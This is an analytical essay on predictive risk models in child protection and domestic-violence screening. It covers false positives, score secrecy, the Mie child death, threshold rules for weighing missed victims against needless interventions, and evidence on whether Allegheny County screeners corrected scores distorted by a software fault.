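The agency acknowledged in an internal audit that the model's predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. The audit also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. If the agency dropped the model but still reviewed a few hundred cases a month, it would probably review more families without cause. The review's effect on these families is unknown because the agency has not studied how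 it changes outcomes. The agency told The Markup that an experiment was not feasible.

Parents' accounts of investigations are often harrowing. Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Brooklyn, told The Markup that she threw up from anxiety when investigators first came in 2021. They came again a year later, and the agency eventually judged both reports unfounded. She blamed an ex-boyfriend for the first and a business partner for the second. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York. Some were under great stress when they signed forms releasing their medical records, for example in an emergency room after a child's fall. One said that when she refused to sign, the agency lied to a judge and stopped her visits with her children.

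A hotline call can lead to all of this with no model involved. The accounts show how much is at stake when a model causes or prolongs an unnecessary investigation, but not how often that happens. Only two of the 13 parents had heard of the agency's algorithms. *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026), a conference abstract that appears to come from the same project, reports that parents described "feeling" the effects of judgements they could not see, through caseworkers' behaviour and the services they had to accept. They may have been right, but a suspicious caseworker without a score could have made them feel the same way. A flag can also bring help. Several parents said that one from the agency had moved them up the queue for public housing.

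The model can also prevent investigations. A low score can lead a screener to close a report that would otherwise have resulted in a visit, and the family may never learn that anyone reported them. Interview studies do not include these families, because they have no investigation to describe.

### Staying away from services

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops about the models with 35 people, including 14 parents whom the system had affected and many child protection workers. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. One mother said the models "put a stigma on people themselves", and gave the example of a parent who has to claim welfare after a partner leaves. Another parent said that communities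 would rather hide their struggles than ask for support. A caseworker said that the people with the most contact with public services "get reported on constantly".

A minority of participants saw some benefit. One official thought a model with the right data could make daily decisions less subjective while larger reforms were under way. Another suggested that the label "high need" might be easier to accept than "high risk", though other participants disliked the idea of any label from a model.

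The researchers recruited 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents and most of the others through personal networks, so the survey result is weak evidence about parents in general. Participants also described what they feared or had seen around them, and nobody measured how many families avoided a service because of a model. Chen and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine. In one survey, 10% of patients had felt judged or offended by something in their records. In another, 19% said they would avoid future appointments if a doctor used stigmatising language towards them. People do not always do what they say they would, but the 10% were reporting something that had already happened.

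Parents who worry that using a service will count against them are sometimes correct. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation critical of these tools, obtained Allegheny's data and the weights of a version of its model in use in 2021. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes records that were identical in every input except whether the alleged perpetrator had a history of publicly funded mental health or addiction treatment. Records with such a history scored up to three points higher on the 20-point scale. That increase can move a family from just below the high-risk threshold to above it, where the default is to investigate.

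Voluntary programmes carry less risk, but they can still stigmatise. Allegheny's Hello Baby programme uses a model to decide which new parents are offered extra support, and *AI Mismatches* treats a false positive there as nothing worse than unnecessary information. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, reviewed an earlier county plan for a similar service and noted that if only high-scoring families can get a service, anyone who knows that a family receives it also knows that the family scored high. If people believe that high scores mostly reflect drug use or mental illness, a family may refuse the help to avoid seeming to admit to either. Veale also noted that closer contact with county services gives staff more chances to observe and report a family.

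### Scores that families cannot see

Allegheny does not tell parents or their lawyers the score. In the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, said that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the score to influence the case. Frank also recalled hearing a social worker discuss a mother's score in court in about 2018. She has no proof, and county officials said they could not imagine how that could have happened. The mother's case ended in foster care without her lawyer learning what part the score had played.

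The journalists could not identify any family whom the tool had recommended for a mandatory investigation, because family court is closed and its records are sealed. The complaints about secrecy therefore come mostly from lawyers and former workers. But the concern is practical, because no parent could have noticed when a score was wrong. The county confirmed that for more than two years a software fault sometimes showed staff scores that were too high or too low.

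Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, said she did not support giving parents their scores, because it might discourage them from seeking services. The worry is reasonable because treatment records can raise a score. However, some of Frank's clients already ask her whether the county is watching them because they used public assistance, and she cannot tell them. Secrecy leaves that fear in place, even for parents whose low scores would show them it is unfounded.

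Confidentiality also protects families. Dare and Gambrill recommended that only trained staff who need the score should see it, which stops the label from reaching a teacher, a landlord or an ex-partner. That is a reason to hide the score from other people, but not from the parent. In Colorado, Larimer County planned to share scores with families if it adopted its tool, and a manager there called withholding them unethical. Douglas County said it would share them on request. In New York, even caseworkers are not told when the model has flagged a case. This presumably limits how much the flag influences their view of the family, but it also means that they cannot explain the extra scrutiny to a parent who asks.

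### How a wrong mark outlasts the investigation

An investigation ought to correct a false positive, and Dare and Gambrill rely on this to distinguish Allegheny's tool from predictive policing. Police may stop a young man because other officers have stopped him before, and each stop adds to the record that justifies the next one. They argue that a high score at a child protection hotline instead leads to a home visit meant to find out the family's actual situation and to help.

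A false positive can stay on a family's record even after an investigator finds nothing wrong. Suppose a former partner makes a false report about a mother. The model gives the case a high score, an investigator visits and finds nothing, and the agency closes the case. The report and the investigation stay in the database. When a neighbour complains about noise a year later, the model uses both to calculate a new score.

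Some models rely heavily on this history. Grimon and Mills report that most of the predictive power of the Colorado tool they tested comes from the past child protection involvement of the child and the household, and that the tool does not use the new allegation. A family with two false reports and a trivial third one could therefore score higher than a family whose first report describes a serious injury. New York's model uses the number of calls the agency has received about a child and the length of those calls in minutes.

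Accepting help can lengthen the record further. Two mothers in Washington's essay agreed to "preventive services" such as counselling, although the agency found no maltreatment in either family. One had learned within days of the investigation that the alternatives were court supervision or losing her child. Another New York model, which estimates the risk of repeat maltreatment, uses at least 21 items about enrolment in therapy programmes and at least 70 from the caseworker's assessment of the family. It is unclear whether enrolment raises or lowers the score.

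Allegheny's tool has included variables that never expire. These "ever in" variables, as its developers call them, record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. The jail variable counts any booking, whatever the charge and whether or not the person was convicted. When the ACLU's researchers retrained the model without these variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could apparently remove them with almost no loss of accuracy.

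Removing them would not stop most families' past from affecting their scores, though. Other variables evidently carry much of the same information, or the AUC would have fallen further. Among households with five or more people on the referral, the gap between the shares of Black and other households recommended for investigation narrowed only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

Agencies have a good reason to keep old reports, because a model that ignored all unproven ones would miss some children whose cases screeners had wrongly closed. But an investigation that found nothing is at least weak evidence that the child was safe, while a report that staff closed without a visit doesn't show whether the child was safe. A model should treat the two differently, which it can't do if it only counts past reports.

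A model that reads text could preserve a caseworker's impression of a parent as well as the fact of a past report. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) warns against building such systems on child protection case notes because of the notes' limitations and biases. Caseworkers write the notes, and parents have little control over what goes in them. If one caseworker described an anxious mother as "evasive", a text model could carry that impression into every later score. Japan would have to deal with this problem if it replaced the ticked boxes of its custody tool with written notes, as it plans to.

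### Abused mothers scored as risky parents

A mother who reports violence against her can be investigated herself. Washington describes a 25-year-old student, under the pseudonym Kassy, who went to a police station in 2023 with her baby son to report that his father had assaulted her. The officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. Investigators arrived that night and told her to undress the baby in front of them, so she had to wake him. A caseworker later told her that the concern was her partner's behaviour, but by her account nobody investigated him. The agency found no maltreatment. In one of Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, another mother described calling a domestic violence hotline and then losing her child after an investigation.

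A risk score did not trigger Kassy's investigation, but the investigation could raise her score if somebody makes another report. Her file will then show a past investigation of a single-parent household, and a model that counts past involvement will probably score her higher than a mother who never told the police.

Mandel and Reymundo Mandel argue in *Transparent Tools, Positive Outcomes* that this is a general defect. They write that most child protection models do not record patterns of coercive control or treat the abuser's behaviour as a separate variable, so they attribute the danger to the survivor. Both work for the Safe & Together Institute, which sells a rival method based on documenting the abuser's conduct, and they cite no test of any model. The parents' accounts are consistent with their argument but are too few to show how common the problem is.

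Public information about Allegheny's tool supports part of the argument. The model does have some data on the abuser, because it uses records on the alleged perpetrator, including jail bookings. But a violent father's history can raise the household's single score, and the screen does not separate his contribution from the mother's. Bookings also provide little information about threats, control of money or other abuse that never led to an arrest, and the steps a mother took to protect her child may not be recorded anywhere.

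The score may accurately predict removal if caseworkers and judges often removed children from abused mothers in the years covered by the training data. A screener who reads the score as a judgement of the mother's parenting would still be wrong about her.

### Patients wrongly marked as victims

Gu and colleagues, who built the Boston model of partner violence, warn that a false positive could lead to unnecessary intervention, emotional distress and damage to the relationship between patient and clinician, even though the label of victim implies no wrongdoing by the patient. They did not measure these risks, since no clinician had yet used the model with patients.

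A patient who is not a victim will also find it hard to prove. Clinicians know that many victims deny abuse, so a denial does not rule it out. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the model flagged 365 victims and 2,565 other women. Suppose staff ask all of them about abuse, half of the victims deny it and all the other women truthfully say no. About 6.6% of the women who said no would be victims, compared with 5% of all the women before scoring, so a woman who told the truth would leave the hospital under slightly more suspicion than when she arrived.

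The label could also make staff less inclined to believe her about other things. *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* found that stereotyping and doubts about the patient's credibility appeared more often in the records of patients injured by violence than in those of patients injured in vehicle crashes. These patients had visible injuries, not flags from a model, and were not necessarily victims of a partner. Still, the finding suggests that clinicians do not always respond to a victim with sympathy.

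An alert in a patient's file also takes away her choice of whom to tell about abuse and when. She may have good reasons to wait, such as money, children or fear of what her partner would do, but every clinician who opens the file sees the alert before she has said anything. Someone who left a violent relationship ten years ago may likewise find it brought up at an appointment about a sore wrist.

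The most serious danger is that an abusive partner sees the record. American patients have had a legal right to read their electronic records since 2021, and a controlling partner may know a woman's password or insist on looking. He could conclude that she has told someone. This danger falls mainly on women whom the model has flagged correctly, so a more accurate model would not remove it. It can also affect women counted as false positives if the hospital defines abuse narrowly. A woman whose partner controls and threatens her but has never hit her might count as a non-case for a model of physical violence, but she would still be at risk.

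### Partners wrongly marked as offenders

A man whom police wrongly rate as likely to attack his partner faces an accusation closer to the one that parents face. He may never have been violent, with the original complaint mistaken or false, or he may have attacked his partner but will not do it again. Either way, he is a false positive for a model that predicts future violence, but the label is untrue of his past only in the first case. Dare and Gambrill advise that staff working with families must not treat people at high risk as though they had already done harm. That advice would protect him in the first case and matter less in the second.

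The likely harms, such as distrust from officers at later calls or a disadvantage in a custody dispute, arise because police files are kept to inform later decisions. They can occur without a model, since an officer who wrongly decides that a man is dangerous also leaves a record. A model can make the error last longer by counting that record again, and the error can spread from one agency to another. In Allegheny, police may arrest a man by mistake after a domestic call and hold him overnight in the county jail. If he later moves in with a woman who has children and somebody reports the family, his booking can raise her household's score, and neither of them will learn why.

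## Weighing a missed victim against a false positive

The harms of wrongly flagging someone have to be weighed against the harms of missing a victim. A missed victim usually goes on being abused, and the abuse sometimes ends in serious injury or death. A low score can add to the danger by reassuring people. If a screener closes a report because of a low score, the agency has already judged the family safe when the next person calls with concerns. In Spain, partners have killed women whom VioGén rated as low-risk.

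Supporters of predictive models put most weight on these cases. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, an advocacy report, argues that reviews of serious incidents too often find earlier contact with the agency, such as closed reports, police calls and emergency room visits that each looked minor and that nobody had connected. This is a good argument for children whom an agency already knows, but a tool that scores reports cannot flag a baby whom nobody has reported. In Japan, 77 children died from abuse in fiscal 2024, and 17 children died within a day of birth, according to Jiji Press' *Child Abuse Deaths in Japan Rise to 77 in FY 2024* (2026).

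Deaths are also rare next to the roughly 215,000 abuse cases that Japanese centres handle in a year. Most missed children suffer months or years of further abuse, and whoever sets the threshold should weigh that average harm as well as the worst case. They should also count only the harm that flagging the child would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm.

### The death in Mie

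The death of a four-year-old girl in Mie in May 2023 became the best-known case in which a model was blamed for missing a victim. In July, The Japan Times reported that the prefecture had decided against custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". A committee appointed by the prefecture met fifteen times and reached a different conclusion in its report, *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024).

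The system's output was the 39% custody rate already described, without a recommendation. The governor said afterwards that no particular percentage settled the matter either way.

Officials made their decision in February 2022, after the girl's nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears. She had told the nursery her mother caused them. National guidance called for staff to go to the child and examine her, but they went first to the mother for an explanation. They spoke to her at the front door and did not inspect the places where the girl had supposedly hurt herself. The bruises were slight, staff could not establish that they came from abuse, and the mother seemed willing to take advice. They left the girl at home and planned regular checks.

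The committee found that the AI analysis played almost no part in this decision. Because of how the office ran the system, results normally arrived the next day, and the login records showed no sign that the caseworker or her managers had looked at them on the day of the decision. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, the supplier says its software shows results immediately, but that would not matter if nobody looked. The figure could still have reassured someone later. The head of the centre said it had not seemed out of place, but the committee's report contains no evidence that it influenced anyone.

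The figure also rested on poor inputs, because staff had ticked "no" on the risk form for items they had not checked. According to a presentation by Mie's child consultation centre, *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, a form with many "unknown" answers tends to get a higher risk level. Marking those items "unknown" might therefore have produced a more worrying result.

Most of what went wrong came later. The girl stopped attending nursery in July 2022. In August the nursery asked the centre to visit, and in December it asked for help again. The centre confirmed that her eldest sister was going to school and took this to mean that the risk was low. On 17 May 2023 it realised that it had not seen the girl for about ten months, and she died nine days later. The criminal trial established that the abuse had been continuous. The committee thought that a caseworker who had seen her in December might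 have noticed neglect.

After the death, the prefecture made face-to-face checks the norm. Its plan, *再発防止策の実行について*, also raised the minimum frequency of checks from every three months to every month for children who were not attending nursery or school. Later measures told staff to consult the AI's risk assessment consistently, which suggests that they had not trusted it too much.

### A rule for the threshold

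Suppose that staff act on every mark, for example by approaching the patient. Let *p* be the probability that she is a victim, *B* the benefit of reaching a victim, and *H* the harm of marking someone who is not one. *B* should already allow for any harm that the mark does to victims themselves. The expected benefit of marking her is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, so marking is worthwhile when

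*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. It is 50% if the two are equal, 16.7% if reaching a victim is worth five false positives, and 9.1% if reaching a victim is worth ten. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) uses the same relation in medicine, where a threshold of 10% implies that the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is nine times the harm of treating one who does not.

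This is one reason why 39% was never a clear "no" in Mie. Reading it that way assumes a threshold of 50%, which is right only if needless custody is as bad as leaving an abused child at home. (Strictly, the rule does not apply to a rate of past custody decisions at all.)

The rule works only with a score that is a true probability. A rank such as Allegheny's 1 to 20 can't be used until someone has worked out how often the predicted event follows each rank. Even then, the result is the probability of the proxy outcome.

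In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the model marked 365 victims and 2,565 other women. At that threshold, marking is better than doing nothing only if finding one victim outweighs about seven false positives. If finding one victim counts as much as ten false positives, the benefit is 3,650 units of *H* and the harm is 2,565, a net gain of 1,085. If it counts as much as five, the benefit is 1,825 and there is a net loss of 740.

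The model can still be useful despite failing at 5 to 1, because the hospital can raise the threshold. The table shows roughly what would happen, assuming for illustration that the scores of victims and of other women each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Ratio of B to H | Threshold | Victims marked | Others marked | Net gain (in units of H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | Original | 365 | 2,565 | +1,085 |
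| 10 to 1 | Moved to 9.1% | 268 | 1,215 | +1,465 |
| 5 to 1 | Original | 365 | 2,565 | −740 |
| 5 to 1 | Moved to 16.7% | 158 | 422 | +368 |

The hospital does better in both cases by moving the threshold, though it misses more victims. On the same assumption, the original threshold would be right only for a ratio of 19 to 1.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation decision curve analysis. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the standard formula for the net benefit per person scored. In the terms used here, with *t* for the threshold, it is

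net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

At a threshold of 9.1%, the original marks have a net benefit of 0.01085. For 10,000 patients, that is equivalent to finding about 108 victims with no false positives. A decision curve plots net benefit at every threshold. People who cannot agree on one ratio may still agree on a range, and the paper recommends averaging over only that range. For example, thresholds from 5% to 20% correspond to ratios from 19 to 1 down to 4 to 1.

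The hospital should also compare the model with approaching every patient. Approaching everyone would reach the 135 victims the model misses at the original threshold, but it would add 6,935 false positives, about 51 for each additional victim reached. The model is therefore the best of the three options if the ratio is between about 7 and 51. The hospital should approach nobody if the ratio is below that range and everybody if it is above.

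### The Manchester police data

Police data from Greater Manchester show how much the ratio matters in practice. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studied 165,064 calls about abuse between current or former partners. English officers normally go through a form of 27 standard questions, called DASH, with the victim, then use their judgement to grade the case as standard, medium or high risk. The researchers counted a case as violent if police received a report of violence with injury, or of a sexual offence, between the same two people within a year. That happened after 11.8% of calls.

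The team trained models on the DASH answers, on two years of police records about the couple, and on both. The records worked better than the answers, and adding the answers helped only slightly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that predicted "no violence" for every call would have been right 88.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the officers' grades, but would have missed every victim.

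Instead, the researchers assumed that a missed case was five, ten or fifteen times as bad as a false positive, without claiming to know the right ratio. For each ratio, they left some of the non-violent calls out of the training data until the model made about that many false positives for each case it missed. The table gives the results on 16,203 calls held back for testing, for a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) using police records. The last two columns apply the ratios of benefit to harm from the threshold rule.

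| Method | Violent cases marked | Violent cases missed | Others marked | Positive predictive value | Net gain at 10 to 1 | Net gain at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high-risk grade | 215 | 1,702 | 1,165 | 15.6% | +985 | −90 |
| Model marking a similar number | 456 | 1,461 | 932 | 32.9% | +3,628 | +1,348 |
| Model trained for 5:1 | 1,078 | 839 | 4,204 | 20.4% | +6,576 | +1,186 |
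| Model trained for 10:1 | 1,330 | 587 | 5,984 | 18.2% | +7,316 | +666 |
| Model trained for 15:1 | 1,451 | 466 | 7,002 | 17.2% | +7,508 | +253 |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the officers because the model marked almost the same number of calls as they did. It found more than twice as many of the violent cases. The comparison may slightly understate the officers' accuracy, since a high-risk grade brings protective services that could have prevented some of the violence they predicted. But when the researchers retrained their models without the high-risk cases, the models performed similarly.

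A training ratio such as 10:1 compares a model's total false positives with its total missed cases, while the threshold rule depends on how many extra false positives it takes to find one more victim. Going from the 10:1 model to the 15:1 model finds 121 more violent cases and adds 1,018 false positives, or about eight for each extra case found. A force that would accept ten false positives to find one more victim should therefore choose the 15:1 model, while one that would accept only five does best with the model that marks as few calls as the officers do.

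More than 80% of the calls flagged by the 10:1 model were false positives, so Grogger and colleagues proposed two stages, like a breast examination followed by a mammogram. The model would first use police records to sort incoming calls, giving low priority to those where it predicted no violence. For the rest, the call handler would ask more questions, and a more precise assessment would later identify the victims who most needed protection. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads only to a few more questions, but a protective measure that restricts somebody's life needs a higher threshold.

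The second stage does not exist yet. The team tried using the DASH answers for it, but the resulting model flagged very few cases, however heavily missed victims were weighted against false positives.

A more serious problem with the first stage is that the model predicts violence over the following year, but the handler has to decide how fast to send a car now. A woman who has never called before could be under attack while she is on the phone, and her clean record would count towards a low priority. Even as a one-year forecast, a non-violent prediction did not mean the caller was safe. In the 10:1 model, 6.6% of the calls predicted to be non-violent were followed by reported violence, compared with 11.8% of all calls. At most, the handler could use the records to move a call up the queue, and use the caller's account to decide whether it could wait.

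### What happens after a victim is found

Counting a missed victim as 10 times as bad as a false positive assumes that finding a victim helps her a lot. The best test of this in health care comes from trials in which clinicians asked women about partner violence. These trials used questions rather than risk models, but with either method, the benefit depends on the same steps after a victim is found.

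In 2009 a large Canadian trial found that screening all women for partner violence did not significantly reduce violence or improve their health or quality of life, according to *Exploring the uptake and framing of research evidence on universal screening for intimate partner violence against women*. A second large trial, in the United States, had very similar results. Editorials published with both trials recommended case-finding instead, which means asking about abuse when something about the patient suggests it. *Health sector responses to intimate partner violence*, a literature review, reports that another trial, WEAVE, also found no difference in its main outcomes, and that women identified by screening often do not take up the help offered.

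The evidence had not changed much by 2025. HealthDay's *USPSTF Screen Women of Reproductive Age for Intimate Partner Violence* (2025) summarises a review of 35 studies with 18,358 participants. Three of the studies were randomised trials comparing screening with no screening. Over three to 18 months, they found no significant reduction in violence, no other benefit and no harm.

Even so, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (2025), a panel that advises American clinicians on preventive care, recommends screening all women of reproductive age, including those who are pregnant or have recently given birth. It gives the recommendation a B grade, as it did in 2018. The recommendation covers women with no recognised signs of abuse, since clinicians should already be assessing patients who show them. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening men.

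The recommendation depends on what happens after a positive answer. The Task Force found that brief interventions did not prevent later violence. The most effective support involved many sessions, such as frequent home visits, and dealt with the woman's health, family and social needs. A clinic that screens women but can offer only a leaflet has little reason to expect the benefit. The failed trials may have the same explanation, although they may also have been too small or too short to detect a modest effect.

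Better detection does not settle how to weigh a missed victim against a false positive, because the clinic still has to help the victims it finds. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which patients answered questions privately on the examination-room computer and clinicians received an alert that did not interrupt their work. The share of patients screened rose from 45% to 65%. The new method identified past-year violence in 1.5% of patients, a large improvement on the 0.1% identified by the earlier spoken questions.

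A hospital can include this in the threshold rule. Suppose sustained support is worth 20 units of *H* to a woman who accepts it. If half the victims accept, *B* is 10 and the threshold is 9.1%. If one in five accepts, *B* falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 20%. If the hospital has no effective support to offer, *B* is close to zero and no score is high enough to justify a mark. Improving the support service can therefore strengthen the case for using a model as much as improving the model can.

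The same reasoning explains why the Task Force can favour asking everyone while a hospital might hesitate to flag one woman in four. A routine question singles nobody out, so its *H* is very small. For older and vulnerable adults, however, the Task Force's clinician summary, *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025), calls the evidence insufficient to judge the balance of benefits and harms. The possible harms it lists include labelling and stigma from false positives, and retaliation or abandonment by the abuser.

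### High risk and high benefit

The rule so far gives every victim the same *B*, but people differ in how much an intervention can help them. One woman, whose former partner ignores every court order, might have a 40% chance of being attacked in the next year, which police visits would lower to 38%. Another might have a 15% chance, which the same visits would lower to 5% because her partner is afraid of losing his job. A risk model would rank the first woman higher, but the visits would prevent five times as much violence if they went to the second.

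An agency therefore cannot tell from a risk score alone whom its services will help. This is no reason for police to abandon the first woman, who may need something else, such as a new home in another town. Brodsky lists better use of limited staff among the benefits of predictive models, on the grounds that they direct attention to the families at greatest risk. That follows only if those families also gain the most from the attention, which is plausible for some services but has to be checked for each one.

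To check this, the agency needs to know what happens to similar people with and without the service, ideally from a randomised trial, and whether the difference is larger for high scorers. Past records are a poor substitute because staff usually gave the most help to the people they were most worried about. A useful service can then look harmful, because the people who received it went on to suffer more violence than those who did not.

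### When there are too few staff

Agencies often lack the staff to act on everyone above the ideal threshold. The 10:1 model would flag 45% of Manchester's domestic abuse calls, about 17,000 a year, whereas officers graded about 3,200 a year as high-risk. In Mie, the two centres with shelters had places for 35 children in total. Kishimoto and Kudo note that staff often cannot take a child into custody because the shelter is full.

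Capacity then sets the threshold. If a hospital's social workers can see 300 patients, they should see the 300 who are likely to gain the most, and the score of the last one becomes the cut-off. A false positive then also does harm by taking a place that would have gone to a victim just below the cut-off. This makes accuracy more valuable. It also makes hiring another social worker more valuable, because that person would reach more victims with the same model.

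An agency that is short of staff should still work out the threshold it would choose if it had enough. The number of people who score between that threshold and the one it uses shows how many it is leaving without help because it can't afford more staff. If it reports only the threshold it uses, the people below it look as though they were never at risk.

### Who should set the ratio

How heavily to weigh a missed victim against a false positive is a value judgement, and knowing how to build a model does not qualify anyone to make it. Grogger and colleagues were right to leave the ratio open. But someone has to choose it, and if no one does so openly, each agency will follow its own habits. In 2014 inspectors compared 28 English and Welsh police forces that used DASH. Ten graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high-risk, and three graded more than 80%. The forces cannot have faced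 such different levels of danger, so they presumably applied very different standards.

Mie Prefecture is a rare example of an agency that wrote down which error it preferred. Before developing its risk assessment, it adopted a policy that put a child's safety above the relationship with the parents, and it told staff to give up the idea that the centre must never be wrong. The policy used a circle to mark an acceptable outcome, custody that later turned out to have been unnecessary, and a cross to mark an unacceptable one, the death of a child whom staff had left at home because they were not certain.

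That is a clear direction, but it doesn't specify how many unnecessary separations would be too many. In the 2022 case, staff still left the girl at home, partly because they could not be sure that the bruises came from abuse, which is the reasoning the policy advised against. A stated ratio can affect decisions under pressure only if it is built into the threshold or the default.

The choice of ratio should probably rest with a public body that answers to voters, after it has heard from survivors, parents who have been investigated and frontline staff. Each group understands one of the two errors better than the other. A ratio chosen in the weeks after a child's death is likely to be too high, because such deaths are front-page news and needless investigations almost never are.

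### Harms that may not fit on one scale

Some people will object to weighing these harms against each other at all, because a child's death and a frightened family are different kinds of harm, and no number of unnecessary visits adds up to a death. The harms also fall on different people. A parent who has done nothing wrong goes through a visit so that someone else's child may be safer, and if the model keeps flagging poor families in particular, a reduction in total harm does not make that fair.

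Every threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. An agency that investigates at a 20% risk but not at 19% is acting as if finding one abused child were worth four needless investigations, even if no one has said so. This is the usual reply to the objection that the harms can't be compared, but it is only a partial answer. The ratio describes the agency's decision without showing that the harms are comparable or that the people who made the decision thought they were.

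A more modest reply is that officials can set the ratio by asking how many families they would be prepared to visit to find one child who is being abused, without measuring the worth of a life. Most people can at least rule out some answers, such as one family or ten thousand, and a decision curve then shows whether the model is useful across the remaining range. The Task Force weighs benefits and harms without a common unit and makes no recommendation where the evidence is insufficient.

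Neither reply deals with the complaint about fairness. An agency can meet part of it by recording who is wrongly flagged as well as how many people are. It can also rule out some actions whatever the ratio, such as removing a child based on a score alone, and use the threshold rule only for the remaining choices. The calculation is easiest to defend for a voluntary offer of help, because a wrongly flagged person can decline it. It is much harder to defend for a compulsory investigation, because the family cannot decline and a large enough *B* could justify almost any number of needless visits.

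## Whether child protection workers correct a wrong score

When an investigation is compulsory, a family's main protection against a wrong score is a worker who can override it. Researchers find it hard to study how often workers override wrong scores, because nobody knows at the time which scores are wrong. They had an unusual chance to do so after a software fault in Allegheny County.

### The software fault

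Until February 2019, the Allegheny tool's query of the county's database wrongly returned zero for some items when screeners ran it, so the model scored families as if part of their history did not exist. The screeners did not know about the fault, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers had seen with scores recalculated from the correct data. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% of calls for which the tool showed no score. That left 11,802 referrals.

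Workers took the tool into account when choosing which referrals to investigate. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after adopting it, probably because the number of investigators limits how many it can handle. But among referrals with a recalculated score high enough to make investigation the default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff did not always investigate when the screen showed investigation as the default, even though closing such a referral required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of the referrals shown with that default, and 57% when the screen showed it in error.

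The clearest sign that workers corrected wrong scores came in the middle of the scale. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the too-low group and 15% of the others. But when the shown score was too high, the top band was the only one where workers clearly investigated less often.

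### What the later version changes

In a 2022 version of the paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues used a slightly different sample and regression models that allowed for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Its table of cases shows how widespread the fault was. Of 10,946 referrals, 53% had a score that was too low, 24% had one that was too high and only 22% had the right one, though most of the errors were small. The effect on the default was larger:

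| | Default investigation shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Should have been shown | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have been shown | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the referrals that should have carried the default were missing it. Staff investigated these referrals about as often as the ones that carried it, which is good evidence that they did not rely on the screen to recognize a serious case.

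The evidence on false alarms is much thinner because it rests on 41 referrals. If the first sample had a similar number, the gap between 66% and 57% comes to about four families and could easily be chance. In the later version, staff investigated these 41 more often than similar referrals without the default, and the investigations led to services less often. Neither difference was significant by the paper's strict standard, but automation bias would produce both. The two versions are compatible because a wrong default may have pushed some families into an investigation even if workers resisted it more than they resisted a correct one.

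The overall investigation rate looks less stable in the later version, falling from 63% before the tool to 57% after. These rates depend heavily on which referrals the researchers exclude, so comparisons within each sample are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Why workers corrected low scores more than high ones

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, comparing those with the same displayed score and similar allegations, ages and numbers of people. The chance of an investigation was 12 percentage points higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, but less than 4 points lower when it was too high.

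They suggest that low scores may be easier to recognise as wrong, or that staff may care more about missing a child than about a needless visit. The first explanation is plausible because a single alarming fact, such as an earlier removal, can show that a 6 is too low, whereas a worker deciding that a 17 is too high has to be fairly sure that nothing alarming is on file, even in unopened records. The fault also made low scores easier to catch, since it mostly hid history that workers could still see elsewhere on their computers. The scores that were too low may also have been further off, leaving more to correct.

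Worker review protected children with misleadingly low scores much better than it protected families with misleadingly high ones. This imbalance is preferable if a missed victim counts for as much as several false positives, but it means workers would have been less effective at correcting a fault that mainly raised scores.

### What the recalculated score cannot show

The recalculated score is what the model would have produced with the right data, but it could still be wrong about a child's risk. In that case, a worker who departed from the shown score and moved closer to the recalculated one would get credit for agreeing with a wrong score.

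Investigators' decisions to open a case are a partial check, since the investigators had met the family and did not know the score. But the same agency makes these decisions too, and they provide no evidence about the families whose reports staff closed.

The fault also did not affect families at random. In the later version, families whose displayed scores were too low were more likely to be under investigation than families with the same recalculated score whose displayed scores were correct. They were also much more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. These families were apparently at higher risk for reasons that the model did not capture even with the right data, so some of the apparent correction may be workers responding to that extra risk.

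Some of the data used to recalculate the scores had also changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. An investigation can uncover such facts, so in a few cases it may have raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

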